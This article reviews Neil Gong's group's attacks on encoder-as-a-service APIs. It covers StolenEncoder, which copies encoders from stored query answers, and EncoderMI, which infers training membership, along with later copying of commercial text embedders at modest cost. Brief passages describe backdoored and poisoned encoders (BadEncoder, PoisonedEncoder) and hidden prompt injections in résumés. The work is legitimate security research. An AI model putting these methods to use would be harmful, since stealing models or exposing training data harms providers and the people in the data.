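# Neil Zhenqiang Gong's research on stealing pretrained encoders and inferring their training data

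## Pretrained encoders sold as a service, and Gong's research on their security

A pretrained encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, which other programs can use in place of the image. A company trains the encoder once on a very large collection of unlabelled images, and the same encoder then serves many tasks, such as reading traffic signs or recognising handwritten digits. Because training is expensive, some companies keep the encoder on their own servers and sell access to it. A customer uploads an image and gets back its feature vector. This is called encoder as a service (EaaS).

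Neil Zhenqiang Gong, a computer security researcher at Duke University, and his group asked what an outsider can find out about such an encoder by doing only what a paying customer does. Hongbin Liu, Jinyuan Jia and colleagues (2021), in *EncoderMI*, inferred whether a given image was in an encoder's training data. Yupei Liu, Jinyuan Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, trained a working copy of an encoder from its answers. Gong is the last author of both papers. Hongbin Liu and Jia share the first authorship of EncoderMI, and Yupei Liu is the first author of StolenEncoder. (The two Lius are different people, and Hongbin Liu is also a co-author of StolenEncoder.)

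### How a customer uses an encoder

*Big Security Issues of Big Foundation Models*, the slides of a talk Gong gave on 4 April 2023, uses traffic sign recognition as its running example. A customer has some photographs of signs, each with a label such as "stop" or "yield". The customer sends each photograph to the encoder, which returns a feature vector, and stores that vector with the photograph's label. The customer then trains a downstream classifier, a small network that may have only one layer, on these pairs. To read a new sign, the customer sends its photograph to the encoder and feeds the resulting vector into the classifier, which outputs a label. The encoder never changes. Because it already does the hard work of turning pixels into a useful description, the customer needs only a small number of labelled photographs.

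In machine learning as a service, an older kind of cloud service, the provider hosts a finished classifier. The customer sends only the images to be classified, and the API returns a label or a set of confidence scores. With EaaS, the customer owns the classifier, sends both training and test images, and receives a feature vector for each image.

The difference between returning a label and returning a feature vector matters for security. A label is one item from a fixed list, while a feature vector is a long list of numbers that must be informative enough for tasks the provider doesn't know about, so the provider can't easily trim it to what one customer needs. Feature vectors also change the attacker's problem. Yupei Liu and colleagues point out that methods for stealing classifiers compare labels or confidence scores, and that these methods do worse when adapted to feature vectors.

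Clarifai, an AI company, sells its General Embedding encoder as a service. Yupei Liu and colleagues also count OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as an EaaS. OpenAI had released the earlier GPT and GPT-2 openly but put GPT-3 behind an API, for economic and ethical reasons. A provider may want to protect its investment, or may worry that a public encoder would help people make deepfakes or fake news. In either case, the provider relies on the API to keep the model confidential.

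A customer of such a service has black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but can't see the model's parameters. Hongbin Liu and colleagues call this the most difficult and most general setting for an outsider. They are right, because anyone with fuller access can also do everything a black-box user can.

### Contrastive learning

The training images have no labels, so the encoder has to learn from the images alone. Contrastive learning uses the fact that a photograph of a dog still shows the same dog after being cropped, mirrored or turned grey. The training software makes copies with random changes like these, and each copy is called an augmented view.

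Suppose there are two photographs, one of a dog and one of a truck. The software makes two views of the dog, A (a close crop) and B (a mirrored copy), and one view of the truck, C. The encoder turns each view into a feature vector. Training then adjusts the encoder's parameters, without using labels such as "dog", so that the vectors of A and B point in nearly the same direction and the vector of C points in a different one. A and B are called a positive pair, and C forms a negative pair with each of them.

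SimCLR, a contrastive method from 2020 that both of Gong's papers use as an example, turns this into a formula. It takes a batch of $N$ images and makes two views of each, $2N$ views in all. For a view $x_i$ whose partner is $x_j$, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(h(f(x_i)), h(f(x_j)))/\tau\right)}{\sum_{k=1,\,k\neq i}^{2N} \exp\left(\mathrm{sim}(h(f(x_i)), h(f(x_k)))/\tau\right)}$$

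Here $f$ is the encoder and $h$ is the projection head, a small extra network on top of the encoder during training. Sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The temperature $\tau$ is a constant that controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The numerator measures how close a view is to its partner, and the denominator adds up how close it is to all the other views in the batch, including its partner. The loss is small when the partner's term makes up nearly all of that sum. SimCLR adds up the losses of all positive pairs and adjusts $f$ and $h$ together to reduce the total.

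To put numbers on the dog and the truck, set $\tau$ to 0.5. If A is exactly as similar to C as it is to B, the partner accounts for half the sum and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training raises the similarity of A and B to 0.9 and lowers that of A and C to 0.1, the partner's share rises to about 0.83 and the loss falls to about 0.18. (A real batch would also hold a second view of the truck, and views of many other images.)

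The loss acts on $h(f(x))$, but an API customer receives $f(x)$. The loss therefore pushes the feature vectors of A and B together only indirectly, and one has to measure how similar they end up.

MoCo, another method that Gong's group works with, has the same aim but forms its negative pairs by comparing each new view with a queue of vectors from recent batches. A second, slowly changing copy of the encoder produces the queued vectors, so old and new vectors stay comparable.

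OpenAI collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and used them to train CLIP's two encoders together, one for images and one for text. In a batch of $N$ pairs, CLIP makes one augmented view of each image and compares it with all $N$ texts, which gives $N$ correct pairs and $N(N-1)$ incorrect ones. Training makes the two vectors in a correct pair more similar and those in an incorrect pair less similar. CLIP can then classify an image without any labelled images. The user writes a sentence for every class, such as "A photo of a dog", and picks the class whose sentence has the vector most similar to the image's.

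Hongbin Liu and colleagues argue that CLIP gives two views of one image similar feature vectors, even though it never compares the views directly, because both vectors end up close to the vector of the same text. The argument is sound, but it only gives a loose guarantee, since two vectors that each lie 30 degrees from the text's vector could lie 60 degrees from each other.

### The property that both studies use

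This training makes the encoder give similar feature vectors to views of the same image, and both studies use that similarity. Yupei Liu and colleagues save money by using one vector from the API in place of the vectors of an image's augmented views. Hongbin Liu and colleagues examine how strong the similarity is, expecting it to be stronger for images in the training data because an encoder tends to fit those images too closely (overfitting).

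Copying an encoder works best when the similarity is high for every image, including images from outside the training data, while membership inference needs a gap in similarity between the training images and all others. Both conditions can hold if the gap is small compared with the overall level of similarity.

Gong's group later returned to the question of how similar the vectors are, for a different purpose. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Hongbin Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six encoders from the CLIP family and from DINO v2, a family of image encoders that Meta trained on 142 million images. They applied nine common edits, including JPEG compression, brightness changes and several kinds of blur, and concluded that the encoders are generally not robust to them. They mainly measured the radius of the smallest ball that contains the feature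 vectors of all the edited copies of an image. A radius of 0 means the vectors are identical, and a radius of 1 means they spread evenly in all directions.

For a large CLIP model, the average radius on ImageNet, a standard photo dataset, was 0.084 under JPEG compression and 0.108 under defocus blur. For a DINO v2 model of the same architecture and size, the corresponding averages were 0.038 and 0.146. Glass blur, the worst case for CLIP on ImageNet, cut a CLIP classifier's accuracy from 68.4 to 59.0 percent.

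But these radii are small. The feature vectors in the study all have length 1, and two such vectors inside a ball of radius $r$ must have a cosine similarity of at least $1 - 2r^2$, which is 0.957 for a radius of 0.146. So it still seems fair to call these vectors "similar", even though the small differences between them can lower a classifier's accuracy by nine points. The nine edits also only partly match those used in contrastive training, since they include brightness and contrast changes but not random cropping.

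### Gong's research on encoders

In the 2023 talk, Gong compared foundation models, the wider term for large pretrained models that many applications build on, to operating systems. His diagram of an AI system puts the foundation model between the processors below and the applications above. He concluded that an insecure foundation model is a "single point of failure", and that securing the model secures the AI ecosystem. The first claim is persuasive, but the second seems too strong, since an application can have its own flaws even if the model is secure.

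The comparison best fits his group's work on tampering. In Jia, Liu and Gong's *BadEncoder* (2021), an attacker alters an encoder so that classifiers customers later build on it give a chosen label to any image with a certain mark, such as a white square. In Liu, Jia and Gong's *PoisonedEncoder* (2022), the attacker plants crafted images in the unlabelled training data, without touching the encoder itself, so that later classifiers mislabel particular images of the attacker's choice. Robust Encoder as a Service, by Wenjie Qu, Jia and Gong (2023), is a defence that adds a second API, which customers can use to work out how much an image can be altered before their classifier's answer might change.

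EncoderMI and StolenEncoder fit the comparison less well. Copying an encoder harms the provider but does not affect customers' classifiers. Membership inference harms the people whose images are in the training data, or a provider that used those images without permission. Gong spent a third of the talk on EncoderMI, which he presented as a tool for auditing the use of data, and one slide near the end on StolenEncoder.

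Duke University's page *Neil Gong* lists him as an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering, a post he has held since 2024 according to the university's directory of scholars. Much of his recent work concerns language models. Duke names him as principal investigator of a National Science Foundation grant for 2025 to 2029 on prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that an AI system will read. A study Gong co-wrote found such instructions in about 1 percent of 200,000 résumés, according to Kingery's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (2026). Gong told Kingery that AI agents combine material from many sources in one prompt, and that if any source is untrustworthy "an attacker can manipulate the whole prompt". His focus has shifted from the security of the model to the security of its input, but he still works on encoders, as the robustness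 study of 2026 shows.

### What an API can leak

A provider that sells feature vectors has at least two secrets to protect, the model's function (which vector it returns for which image) and the membership of its training data (which images the provider used). *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) lists both among ten problems, six of confidentiality, three of integrity (tampering) and one of availability. It describes the theft of encoders as an open question, which the group later addressed with StolenEncoder.

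StolenEncoder copies a large encoder's function without trying to recover its exact weights, the numbers inside the network. The chapter calls both kinds of attack "parameter stealing", though they achieve very different things. Researchers have used queries to recover the exact coefficients of linear classifiers and the exact parameters of a two-layer network. StolenEncoder's copy may even have a different architecture from the original, in which case their weights could not match. The attack succeeds if classifiers built on the copy are about as accurate as those built on the original.

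Membership inference tests whether an image someone already has was in the training data, while reconstruction tries to produce a training image without having it. As Jia and colleagues recount, researchers had used a person's name to recover images of that person's face from a face recognition model, and had extracted passages of training text from the language model GPT-2. Jia and colleagues knew of no such attack on image encoders in 2021, but they sketched one against CLIP that would search for an image whose feature vector is as close as possible to that of the text "A photo of" followed by someone's name.

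The two secrets are partly linked. A perfect copy would return the same vectors as the original, so anyone who had one could run a membership test on it without querying the provider again. But StolenEncoder's copies are approximate, and the attacker trains them on other images, so they might well lose the slight extra similarity that marks a training image.

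## StolenEncoder: copying an encoder by querying it

StolenEncoder, a method by Yupei Liu and colleagues, trains an approximate copy of an encoder from the feature vectors that the encoder's API returns. The attacker wants classifiers built on the copy to be about as accurate as classifiers built on the target encoder, and wants to make few queries because the provider charges for each one. An attacker who achieves both can stop paying for the service or sell access to the copy.

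The attacker starts with a surrogate dataset of unlabelled images. These may be part of the target's training data (if the provider collected public images from the internet), new images of the same kind, or images of a different kind. The attacker may or may not know the target's architecture (the layout of its network). In most of the experiments the attacker knows neither the training data nor the architecture, and picks a powerful architecture for the copy. The attacker also doesn't need to know which contrastive method the provider used, because the attack doesn't use contrastive learning.

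### The loss function

Call the target encoder $f_t$, the copy $f_s$ and the surrogate dataset $D$. The obvious approach is to send every image $x$ in $D$ to the API and train the copy to return the same vectors. That gives the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} d(f_t(x), f_s(x))$$

where $|D|$ is the number of images and $d$ is the distance between two vectors (ordinary straight-line distance, by default). With only a few thousand images this works badly, because the copy can match the vectors of those images and still behave quite differently on others.

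Augmented views give the copy more to learn from. Let $\mathcal{A}(x)$ be a random view of $x$, which by default means some mix of mirroring, colour changes and greyscale. A second loss compares the two encoders on these views:

$$\mathcal{L}_2' = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} d(f_t(\mathcal{A}(x)), f_s(\mathcal{A}(x)))$$

Querying the encoder this way is expensive because the attacker's software makes a new view of every image in each epoch (one pass through the dataset), and the attacker pays for a query on each view. With 2,500 images and 100 epochs, that makes 250,000 queries for the views and 2,500 for the originals, or 252,500 in all.

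StolenEncoder avoids this by reusing the answers it already has. Contrastive learning has trained the target to give an image and its views similar vectors, so $f_t(\mathcal{A}(x))$ should be close to $f_t(x)$, which the attacker has already paid for and stored. Swapping one for the other gives

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} d(f_t(x), f_s(\mathcal{A}(x)))$$

The attacker then minimises $\mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda\mathcal{L}_2$. Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 20, so the views are weighted far more heavily than the originals. The whole attack now needs 2,500 queries.

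The attacker sends each surrogate image to the API once, stores the returned vectors, and doesn't contact the provider again. The copy starts with random parameters and trains on the images in batches of 64. For each batch, the training software makes fresh views, computes both losses against the stored vectors, and adjusts the copy's parameters to reduce the total.

With $\mathcal{L}_2$ in place of $\mathcal{L}_2'$, the copy learns to produce the same output for a photograph and its grey version, even where the target's outputs differ, instead of learning how the target responds to the grey version. The copy could therefore be less faithful to the target but more stable than it.

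Wu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Refine, Discriminate and Align*, object to this shortcut. They argue that the attacker's images usually differ from the target's training images, and that the target's vectors for different views of an unfamiliar image may not be very similar. They plotted the vectors for 500 views of each of five images, and some landed far from the others for the same image. Their attack queries the target with ten views of each image and averages the vectors.

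They seem to be right about the vectors, but the effect on accuracy looks small. When Liu and colleagues ran both versions against an encoder trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of objects, the full 252,500 queries gave 79.11 percent accuracy on traffic signs and the shortcut gave 79.17 percent. Wu and colleagues also cropped their images, which StolenEncoder doesn't do by default. When Liu and colleagues used cropping as the only augmentation, accuracy was 74.82 percent, the lowest of the four augmentations they tested individually.

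### Results on encoders the group trained

The group trained three target encoders with SimCLR, one each on CIFAR10, STL10 (a larger set of photographs) and Food101 (pictures of dishes). The surrogate images came from ImageNet and numbered 5 percent as many as the target's training images. The group then built classifiers on each target and each copy for four tasks: recognizing handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and traffic signs.

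In all twelve combinations, the stolen accuracy was at least 98 percent of the target accuracy. Copying the CIFAR10 encoder took about seven minutes on one GPU, while training the original took 12.5 hours.

Liu and colleagues also compared StolenEncoder with other ways to get an encoder from the same 2,500 images. These are the results on traffic signs, where the target encoder itself, trained on CIFAR10, scored 80.67 percent:

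| Method | Queries | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Copying without augmented views ($\mathcal{L}_1$ only) | 2,500 | 51.50% |
| Training an encoder locally with SimCLR | 0 | 71.40% |
| Copying with a query for every view ($\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2'$) | 252,500 | 79.11% |
| StolenEncoder ($\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$) | 2,500 | 79.17% |

Copying the encoder without augmented views scored 20 points lower than training one locally without querying the target, so the attack depends heavily on augmentation. Local training came within about eight points of StolenEncoder. With 1,500 images the gap was wider, with local training at 66.42 percent and StolenEncoder at 77.73 percent, which suggests that stealing helps most when the attacker has very few images.

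The source of the surrogate images hardly mattered. For the CIFAR10 target, images from its own training set, unused CIFAR10 images and ImageNet images all gave results within a point of each other. The distance measure mattered a lot. Replacing straight-line distance with cosine distance, which ignores how long the vectors are, cut the accuracy from 79.43 to 61.07 percent. (The 79.43 comes from another run of the same default settings as the 79.17, so differences of a few tenths mean little.)

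### Google's ImageNet encoder, CLIP and Clarifai

The group then copied three encoders built by companies. Google's ImageNet encoder and OpenAI's CLIP were public and served as stand-ins for large private encoders. Clarifai's General Embedding encoder was a paid service whose architecture and training data the group didn't know. The surrogate images came from STL10, with 64,058 used for Google's encoder, all 113,000 for CLIP and 5,000 for Clarifai's. The table gives the target accuracy and then the stolen accuracy, in percent.

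| Target | Digits | Clothing | House numbers | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 98.18 / 98.70 | 91.49 / 89.91 | 72.73 / 78.56 | 75.29 / 76.96 |
| CLIP | 98.66 / 96.56 | 90.37 / 84.75 | 70.87 / 71.27 | 80.46 / 74.50 |
| Clarifai | 97.39 / 97.04 | 89.57 / 88.15 | 67.21 / 68.42 | 61.00 / 58.16 |

The stolen accuracy was never below about 93 percent of the target accuracy. Liu and colleagues told Clarifai that its encoder was vulnerable.

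Copying CLIP took 53.9 hours on one GPU. Liu and colleagues compare this with the 255,744 GPU hours (592 GPUs for 432 hours) that OpenAI used for training. But OpenAI's paper on CLIP gives that figure for the largest ResNet in the CLIP family, which needs roughly 64 times the computation of the ResNet50 that the group copied. At that ratio, training the ResNet50 would have taken about 4,000 GPU hours, which is about 70 times what copying took, not several thousand times.

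Clarifai charged $3.20 per 1,000 queries, so 5,000 queries cost $16. Liu and colleagues compare this with the $931.60 they paid Clarifai for the feature vectors needed to build and test the four classifiers, at one query for each of 291,128 images. That figure is not Clarifai's cost of training the encoder, which is unknown. A heavy user could save a lot of money by copying the encoder first, but a customer with 1,000 photographs would pay Clarifai $3.20, less than the cost of stealing the encoder.

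### What the accuracy figures measure

On house numbers, the copies of the group's own encoders scored much higher than the originals. The STL10 encoder scored 56.97 percent and its copy 73.50, a ratio of 129 percent. Liu and colleagues suspect that ImageNet, the source of the surrogate images, resembles house numbers more than the targets' training data does. They also copied a weak encoder with an older architecture, VGG19, which scored 26.88 percent on traffic signs, while its copy scored 41.69. A faithful copy of a bad encoder would also be bad, so these ratios measure how useful a copy is and give little evidence of whether it returns the same vectors. The attacker wanted a useful encoder, so this doesn't count against the attack, but a high ratio doesn't prove that the copy got its ability from the target.

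The group had already trained an encoder from scratch on 105,000 STL10 images, and it scored 97.63 percent on digits, 89.98 on clothing, 56.97 on house numbers and 74.97 on traffic signs. The copy of CLIP, which used nearly the same photographs, did worse on digits and clothing, about the same on traffic signs and much better on house numbers. The comparison is rough because the two encoders had different architectures and the copy worked with larger images. Still, on three of the four tasks there is no sign that querying CLIP helped the attacker more than training on the same photographs.

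Clarifai's encoder scored only 61 percent on traffic signs, ten points less than the encoder the group trained locally on 2,500 images. Digits, clothing, house numbers and traffic signs are narrow tasks with small pictures, and they probably don't require much of what a large general encoder has learned. A test on hundreds of kinds of everyday objects would have been more convincing.

For the test on Google's encoder, the group switched to STL10 to avoid using the encoder's training data, but STL10's images came from ImageNet, so they may overlap with that data. This probably makes little difference, because the source of the images mattered little elsewhere.

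Liu and colleagues copied only CLIP's image encoder. An attacker would also need the text encoder to classify images from written descriptions, as CLIP can. They didn't test whether the copy's vectors still match CLIP's text vectors, which would have been a good check of how faithful the copy is.

### Cont-Steal and later attacks on image encoders

Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can't Steal?*, presented a rival attack called Cont-Steal, which they posted in the same month as StolenEncoder. It brings contrastive learning into the theft. The attacker makes two views of each surrogate image, sends one to the target and gives the other to the copy. If $s_i$ is the copy's vector for image $i$ and $t_i$ is the target's, the loss for that image is

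$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(s_i, t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(s_i, t_k)/\tau) + \sum_{k \neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(s_i, s_k)/\tau)}$$

This is SimCLR's loss, except that the target supplies one vector in each positive pair. Training pulls $s_i$ towards $t_i$ and pushes it away from both encoders' vectors for other images. StolenEncoder treats each image separately, while Cont-Steal also uses the relations between images. In one test, removing the copy's own vectors from the second sum cut the copy's agreement with the target from 81.7 to 31.4 percent.

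Agreement compares the predictions of a classifier built on the copy with those of a classifier built on the target. It is a better measure than accuracy of how faithful the copy is to the target, though two good classifiers will often agree because both are right.

Sha and colleagues compared StolenEncoder with Cont-Steal on an encoder trained on CIFAR10, which was also the downstream task. StolenEncoder reached 76.7 percent accuracy and Cont-Steal 82.8 percent when the surrogate dataset was STL10, and 80.8 and 85.4 percent when it was CIFAR10 itself. The researchers also copied CLIP using STL10 images, and the copy agreed with CLIP on 90.5 percent of CIFAR10 predictions, compared with 55.0 percent for a simple attack without contrastive learning. This is better evidence than the StolenEncoder paper gives that an attacker can copy CLIP's behaviour, because the task is recognising objects.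 Agreement fell to 59.8 percent when the surrogate images showed only clothing.

Cont-Steal needs more queries, though, because it sends the target a new view of every image in every epoch. Sha and colleagues put the cost of these queries at $10, assuming $1 per 1,000. That pays for one view each of 10,000 images, so the figure seems too low for an attack that repeats the queries for up to 100 epochs.

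Wu and colleagues combined a contrastive loss with their stored averages. Against an encoder trained on CIFAR10, they beat Cont-Steal by an average of 1.22 points over seven tasks with 1 percent as many queries, and by 5.20 points with 10 percent as many. Against Google's ImageNet encoder and CLIP, the stolen encoders reached about 81 to 99 percent of the target's accuracy. Querying first and training later therefore still worked, with ten queries per image instead of one.

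According to Wang and Luan's *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), attackers can also use a copy to recover training data or to craft adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. In Sha and colleagues' strongest test of adversarial examples, images crafted on a Cont-Steal copy cut the target classifier's accuracy to 13.1 percent. Images crafted on an unrelated model cut it to 19.4 percent, so most of the drop didn't require a copy.

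### Commercial embedding services

The best evidence on commercial services comes from text encoders. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) copied text-embedding-3-large and embed-english-v3.0, the leading text encoders that OpenAI and Cohere were selling at the time. Customers use these mainly for search. The encoder turns a question and a collection of documents into vectors, and the search returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the question's.

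Tamber and colleagues collected vectors for about 8.7 million questions and passages and trained BERT, an older public language model, to return the same vectors. They used cosine distance, which had done badly in StolenEncoder. It works here because both APIs return vectors of length 1, so ignoring length loses no information. The squared straight-line distance between two such vectors is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The queries cost about $88 for OpenAI and $68 for Cohere, and renting a GPU to train the larger copy cost about $198, so the total was under $300 for each API.

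The scores below rate the first ten search results from 0 to 100, with more credit for putting relevant documents near the top.

| Test | OpenAI | Copy | Cohere | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches like those in the training text | 71.7 | 68.8 | 71.1 | 71.8 |
| Searches on other subjects | 52.5 | 46.7 | 52.8 | 47.1 |
| Other subjects, copy encodes only the questions | 52.5 | 47.4 | 52.8 | 51.9 |

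On unfamiliar subjects, the copies kept about 89 percent of the original score. The last row tests how faithful the copy is to the original, and StolenEncoder has no such test. The copy's vector for a question has to land near the original encoder's vectors for the right documents, so a copy that was useful in some different way would fail. The copy of Cohere's encoder passed almost perfectly. Tamber and colleagues suspect that Cohere also built its encoder from BERT, because its public software for splitting text into tokens is BERT's. Cohere had also published its vectors for the same passages, so an attacker could have had much of the training data for free.

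When Tamber and colleagues tried Cont-Steal's loss on a smaller sample, it did worse than plain cosine distance, averaging 47.1 at the better of two temperatures, compared with 52.1 for cosine distance. The loss's advantage on images may not carry over to text, though they didn't tune it much.

As with images, developers had a good alternative to stealing. Tamber and colleagues mention a model that another team trained from the small version of BERT. That model scored 55.1 on a standard search benchmark, where OpenAI reported 55.4 and Cohere 55.0.

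These results don't cover training on a chat model's answers, where the attacker trains a model to write similar text without seeing the original's feature vectors. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that extraction attacks on language APIs differ in their queries and targets, but all need many queries that each look plausible.

Newer work has added little on copying commercial encoders. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, cite only two studies of stealing text encoders, the one by Tamber and colleagues and a 2023 study of non-commercial encoders. Their attack identifies which known encoder a search system uses, without copying it. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) tests commercial text encoders, but measures how much of a text an attacker can recover from its vector.

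There is even less evidence for images. Google and Cohere both sell image encoders, and *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) includes them in a study of what vectors reveal about pictures, not of whether encoders can be copied. Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied the theft of image encoders in *BESA*, but they targeted encoders they had trained themselves on small datasets such as CIFAR10. The evidence that attackers can copy a paid image encoder therefore still seems to come from the group's $16 test of Clarifai in 2022. The text results make it plausible that such copying would work today, but nobody appears to have published a test on a current service.

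## EncoderMI: inferring whether an image was used in training

EncoderMI, a method by Hongbin Liu and colleagues, uses an encoder's feature vectors to infer whether the encoder was trained on a given image. The person running the test, called the inferrer, might be an attacker seeking private information or a photographer checking whether a company used their pictures for training.

### Why EncoderMI compares augmented views

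Earlier membership tests mostly dealt with classifiers. A classifier that overfits tends to be unusually confident about the images it trained on, so its confidence scores for a single image are some evidence of whether that image was in the training data. An encoder outputs a feature vector instead of confidence scores, and nothing obvious in a single vector shows whether the image was used in training.

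Liu and colleagues trained a network to predict, from one feature vector per image, whether the image was in the encoder's training data. It was right 49.5 to 50.7 percent of the time, about as often as guessing (50 percent).

EncoderMI measures the similarity between the vectors of different views of an image. Contrastive training repeatedly pulls these vectors together for each training image. In one of the group's experiments, their average similarity rose for training images as training went on and fell for other images.

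### How the method works

The inferrer doesn't know which images the target encoder was trained on, so they collect a shadow dataset of unlabelled images, split it in half, and train a shadow encoder on one half. The images in that half are the shadow encoder's members, and the rest are its non-members.

For each image $x$ in both halves, the inferrer makes $n$ augmented views, $x^1$ to $x^n$, and gets a feature vector for each from the shadow encoder $f$. They then compute the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors:

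$$M(x) = \{\mathrm{sim}(f(x^i), f(x^j)) : 1 \le i < j \le n\}$$

By default $n$ is 10, which gives $10 \times 9 / 2 = 45$ similarities per image. The inferrer labels each set of 45 similarities "member" or "non-member" and trains an inference classifier on the labeled sets.

Liu and colleagues built three versions of this classifier. The vector version sorts the 45 numbers from highest to lowest and feeds them to a small neural network. The set version uses a network whose output doesn't depend on the order of the numbers. The threshold version averages the numbers and classifies the image as a member if the average reaches a cutoff. The inferrer chooses the cutoff that makes the fewest mistakes on the shadow dataset.

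To test an image on the target encoder, the inferrer sends ten views of it to the API, computes the 45 pairwise similarities and runs the inference classifier on them. The test works only if the target's similarities resemble the shadow encoder's. If the target produced higher similarities than the shadow encoder for every image, the threshold version would classify nearly every image as a member.

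The resemblance should be closer if the inferrer knows the target's architecture, its training method and the kind of images it was trained on. Liu and colleagues tested all eight combinations of knowing and not knowing these three things.

### Results on encoders the group trained

The group trained each target encoder, a ResNet18, with the first version of MoCo for 1,600 epochs on 10,000 images from CIFAR10, STL10 or Tiny-ImageNet (small pictures in 200 categories). The shadow datasets held 20,000 images and didn't overlap with the targets' training data. The group tested each target on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

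| Method | CIFAR10 | STL10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| EncoderMI (vector), inferrer knows all three things | 91.4% | 90.1% | 96.5% |
| EncoderMI (vector), inferrer knows none of them | 86.2% | 81.9% | 88.7% |
| Comparing patches of the image | 64.5% | 67.0% | 68.6% |
| Best method built for classifiers | 55.1% | 54.3% | 51.8% |

The patch method, which the group adapted from a test for text encoders, cuts the image into nine pieces and compares the middle one with the rest. The method does better than guessing, probably because patches are a crude kind of augmented view.

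The inferrer lost surprisingly little accuracy when it knew little about the target. In the CIFAR10 test without any such knowledge, the shadow encoder had a different architecture and was trained on STL10 images with SimCLR instead of MoCo, yet the attack was still 86.2 percent accurate. The simple threshold version was 82.1 to 86.6 percent accurate on CIFAR10, so the average similarity contains most of the information.

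These conditions favour the attack, though, because an encoder trained on views of the same 10,000 images for 1,600 epochs can easily overfit. In the group's experiments, EncoderMI became less accurate as the training set grew. CLIP's training set, with 400 million image-text pairs, is 40,000 times as large as the ones in the table.

### The test on CLIP

Liu and colleagues also tried EncoderMI on CLIP's image encoder, reusing the inference classifiers from their small encoders instead of training a shadow CLIP. OpenAI hasn't published CLIP's training data, so Liu's team had no list of members to check against. They searched Google for 100 everyday words, such as "clock" and "bus", and took 1,000 of the resulting images as "potential members", since OpenAI had also collected images from the internet by keyword. For non-members, they downloaded another 2,000 images with the same words and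 joined them side by side in pairs to make 1,000 new pictures. They built a second test set from Flickr in the same way.

EncoderMI distinguished the two groups of images with 66.3 to 74.9 percent accuracy, depending on the version, the shadow dataset and the test set. Gong's group concluded that real encoders such as CLIP overfit.

This doesn't follow, because joining the pictures could explain the result without any overfitting. One random crop of a joined picture might show a clock and the next a bus, and any good encoder should give those crops different feature vectors, whatever it trained on. Crops of a single photograph of a clock mostly show the clock. EncoderMI would then measure lower similarity for the joined pictures and classify them as non-members. This objection is an inference from the design, and no published source appears to make it. But the group knew how crops of joined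 pictures behave. PoisonedEncoder, their attack on training data, joins two pictures so that random crops show one or the other, as Gong's slides illustrate.

The halves of the joined pictures also came from the same searches as the potential members, so CLIP was about as likely to have trained on them. The joining was the only systematic difference between the two sets of images. Gong's group could have checked whether it explained the result by running the same test on an encoder that had trained on none of these images. If the test had still separated the two sets, membership couldn't have been the reason.

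Even at face value, the accuracy would be too low for most uses. On the Google images, with STL10 as the shadow dataset, the vector version flagged 88.9 percent of the potential members and had 71.0 percent accuracy. The two groups were the same size, so accuracy is the average of the success rates on each. The test was therefore right about $2 \times 71.0 - 88.9 = 53.1$ percent of the non-members and wrongly flagged the other 46.9 percent.

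Suppose an inferrer checks 10,000 images, of which 1 percent are members. The test flags about 89 of the 100 members and about 4,643 of the 9,900 non-members, so only about 2 percent of the 4,732 flagged images are members. This estimate assumes that ordinary photographs trigger false alarms no more often than joined pictures do. If the test mostly detects joining, ordinary photographs would trigger far more false alarms.

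### Later tests on image encoders

In *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested EncoderMI on encoders trained with three successive versions of MoCo. Their result for the version Gong's group had used was very different from that group's. The table shows their results on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. They measured each encoder's quality by labelling test images according to their nearest neighbours among the training images' feature vectors. The last column gives the accuracy of an attack that uses one feature vector per image.

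| Encoder | MoCo version | Encoder quality | EncoderMI | One vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 42.7% | 50.0% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 2 | 52.3% | 59.2% | 61.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 3 | 52.1% | 74.7% | 75.5% |
| ViT-Small | 1 | 41.6% | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| ViT-Small | 2 | 50.9% | 51.5% | 50.9% |
| ViT-Small | 3 | 56.2% | 62.2% | 78.8% |

On the first version of MoCo, EncoderMI did no better than guessing, where Gong's group had reported around 90 percent. Several differences in setup might explain the gap:

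- Sun and colleagues trained each encoder on 20,000 images, twice as many as Gong's group, which should weaken the attack.
- They used CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR10. This probably isn't the reason, because a larger ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 gave 49.4 percent.
- They trained the inference classifier on 2,000 known members and 2,000 non-members of the target itself. Gong's group used 20,000 images and a shadow encoder. Knowing real members should help the attack, but having fewer examples should hurt it.
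- They trained for 2,000 epochs instead of 1,600, which should help the attack if anything.
- They cut MoCo's queue of comparison vectors from the official 65,536 to 16,384. Gong's group reports default settings. If that included the official queue, each of their 10,000 images would have been in it six or seven times, and MoCo would have pushed views of the same image apart as well as pulling them together. It's hard to say how this would affect leakage.

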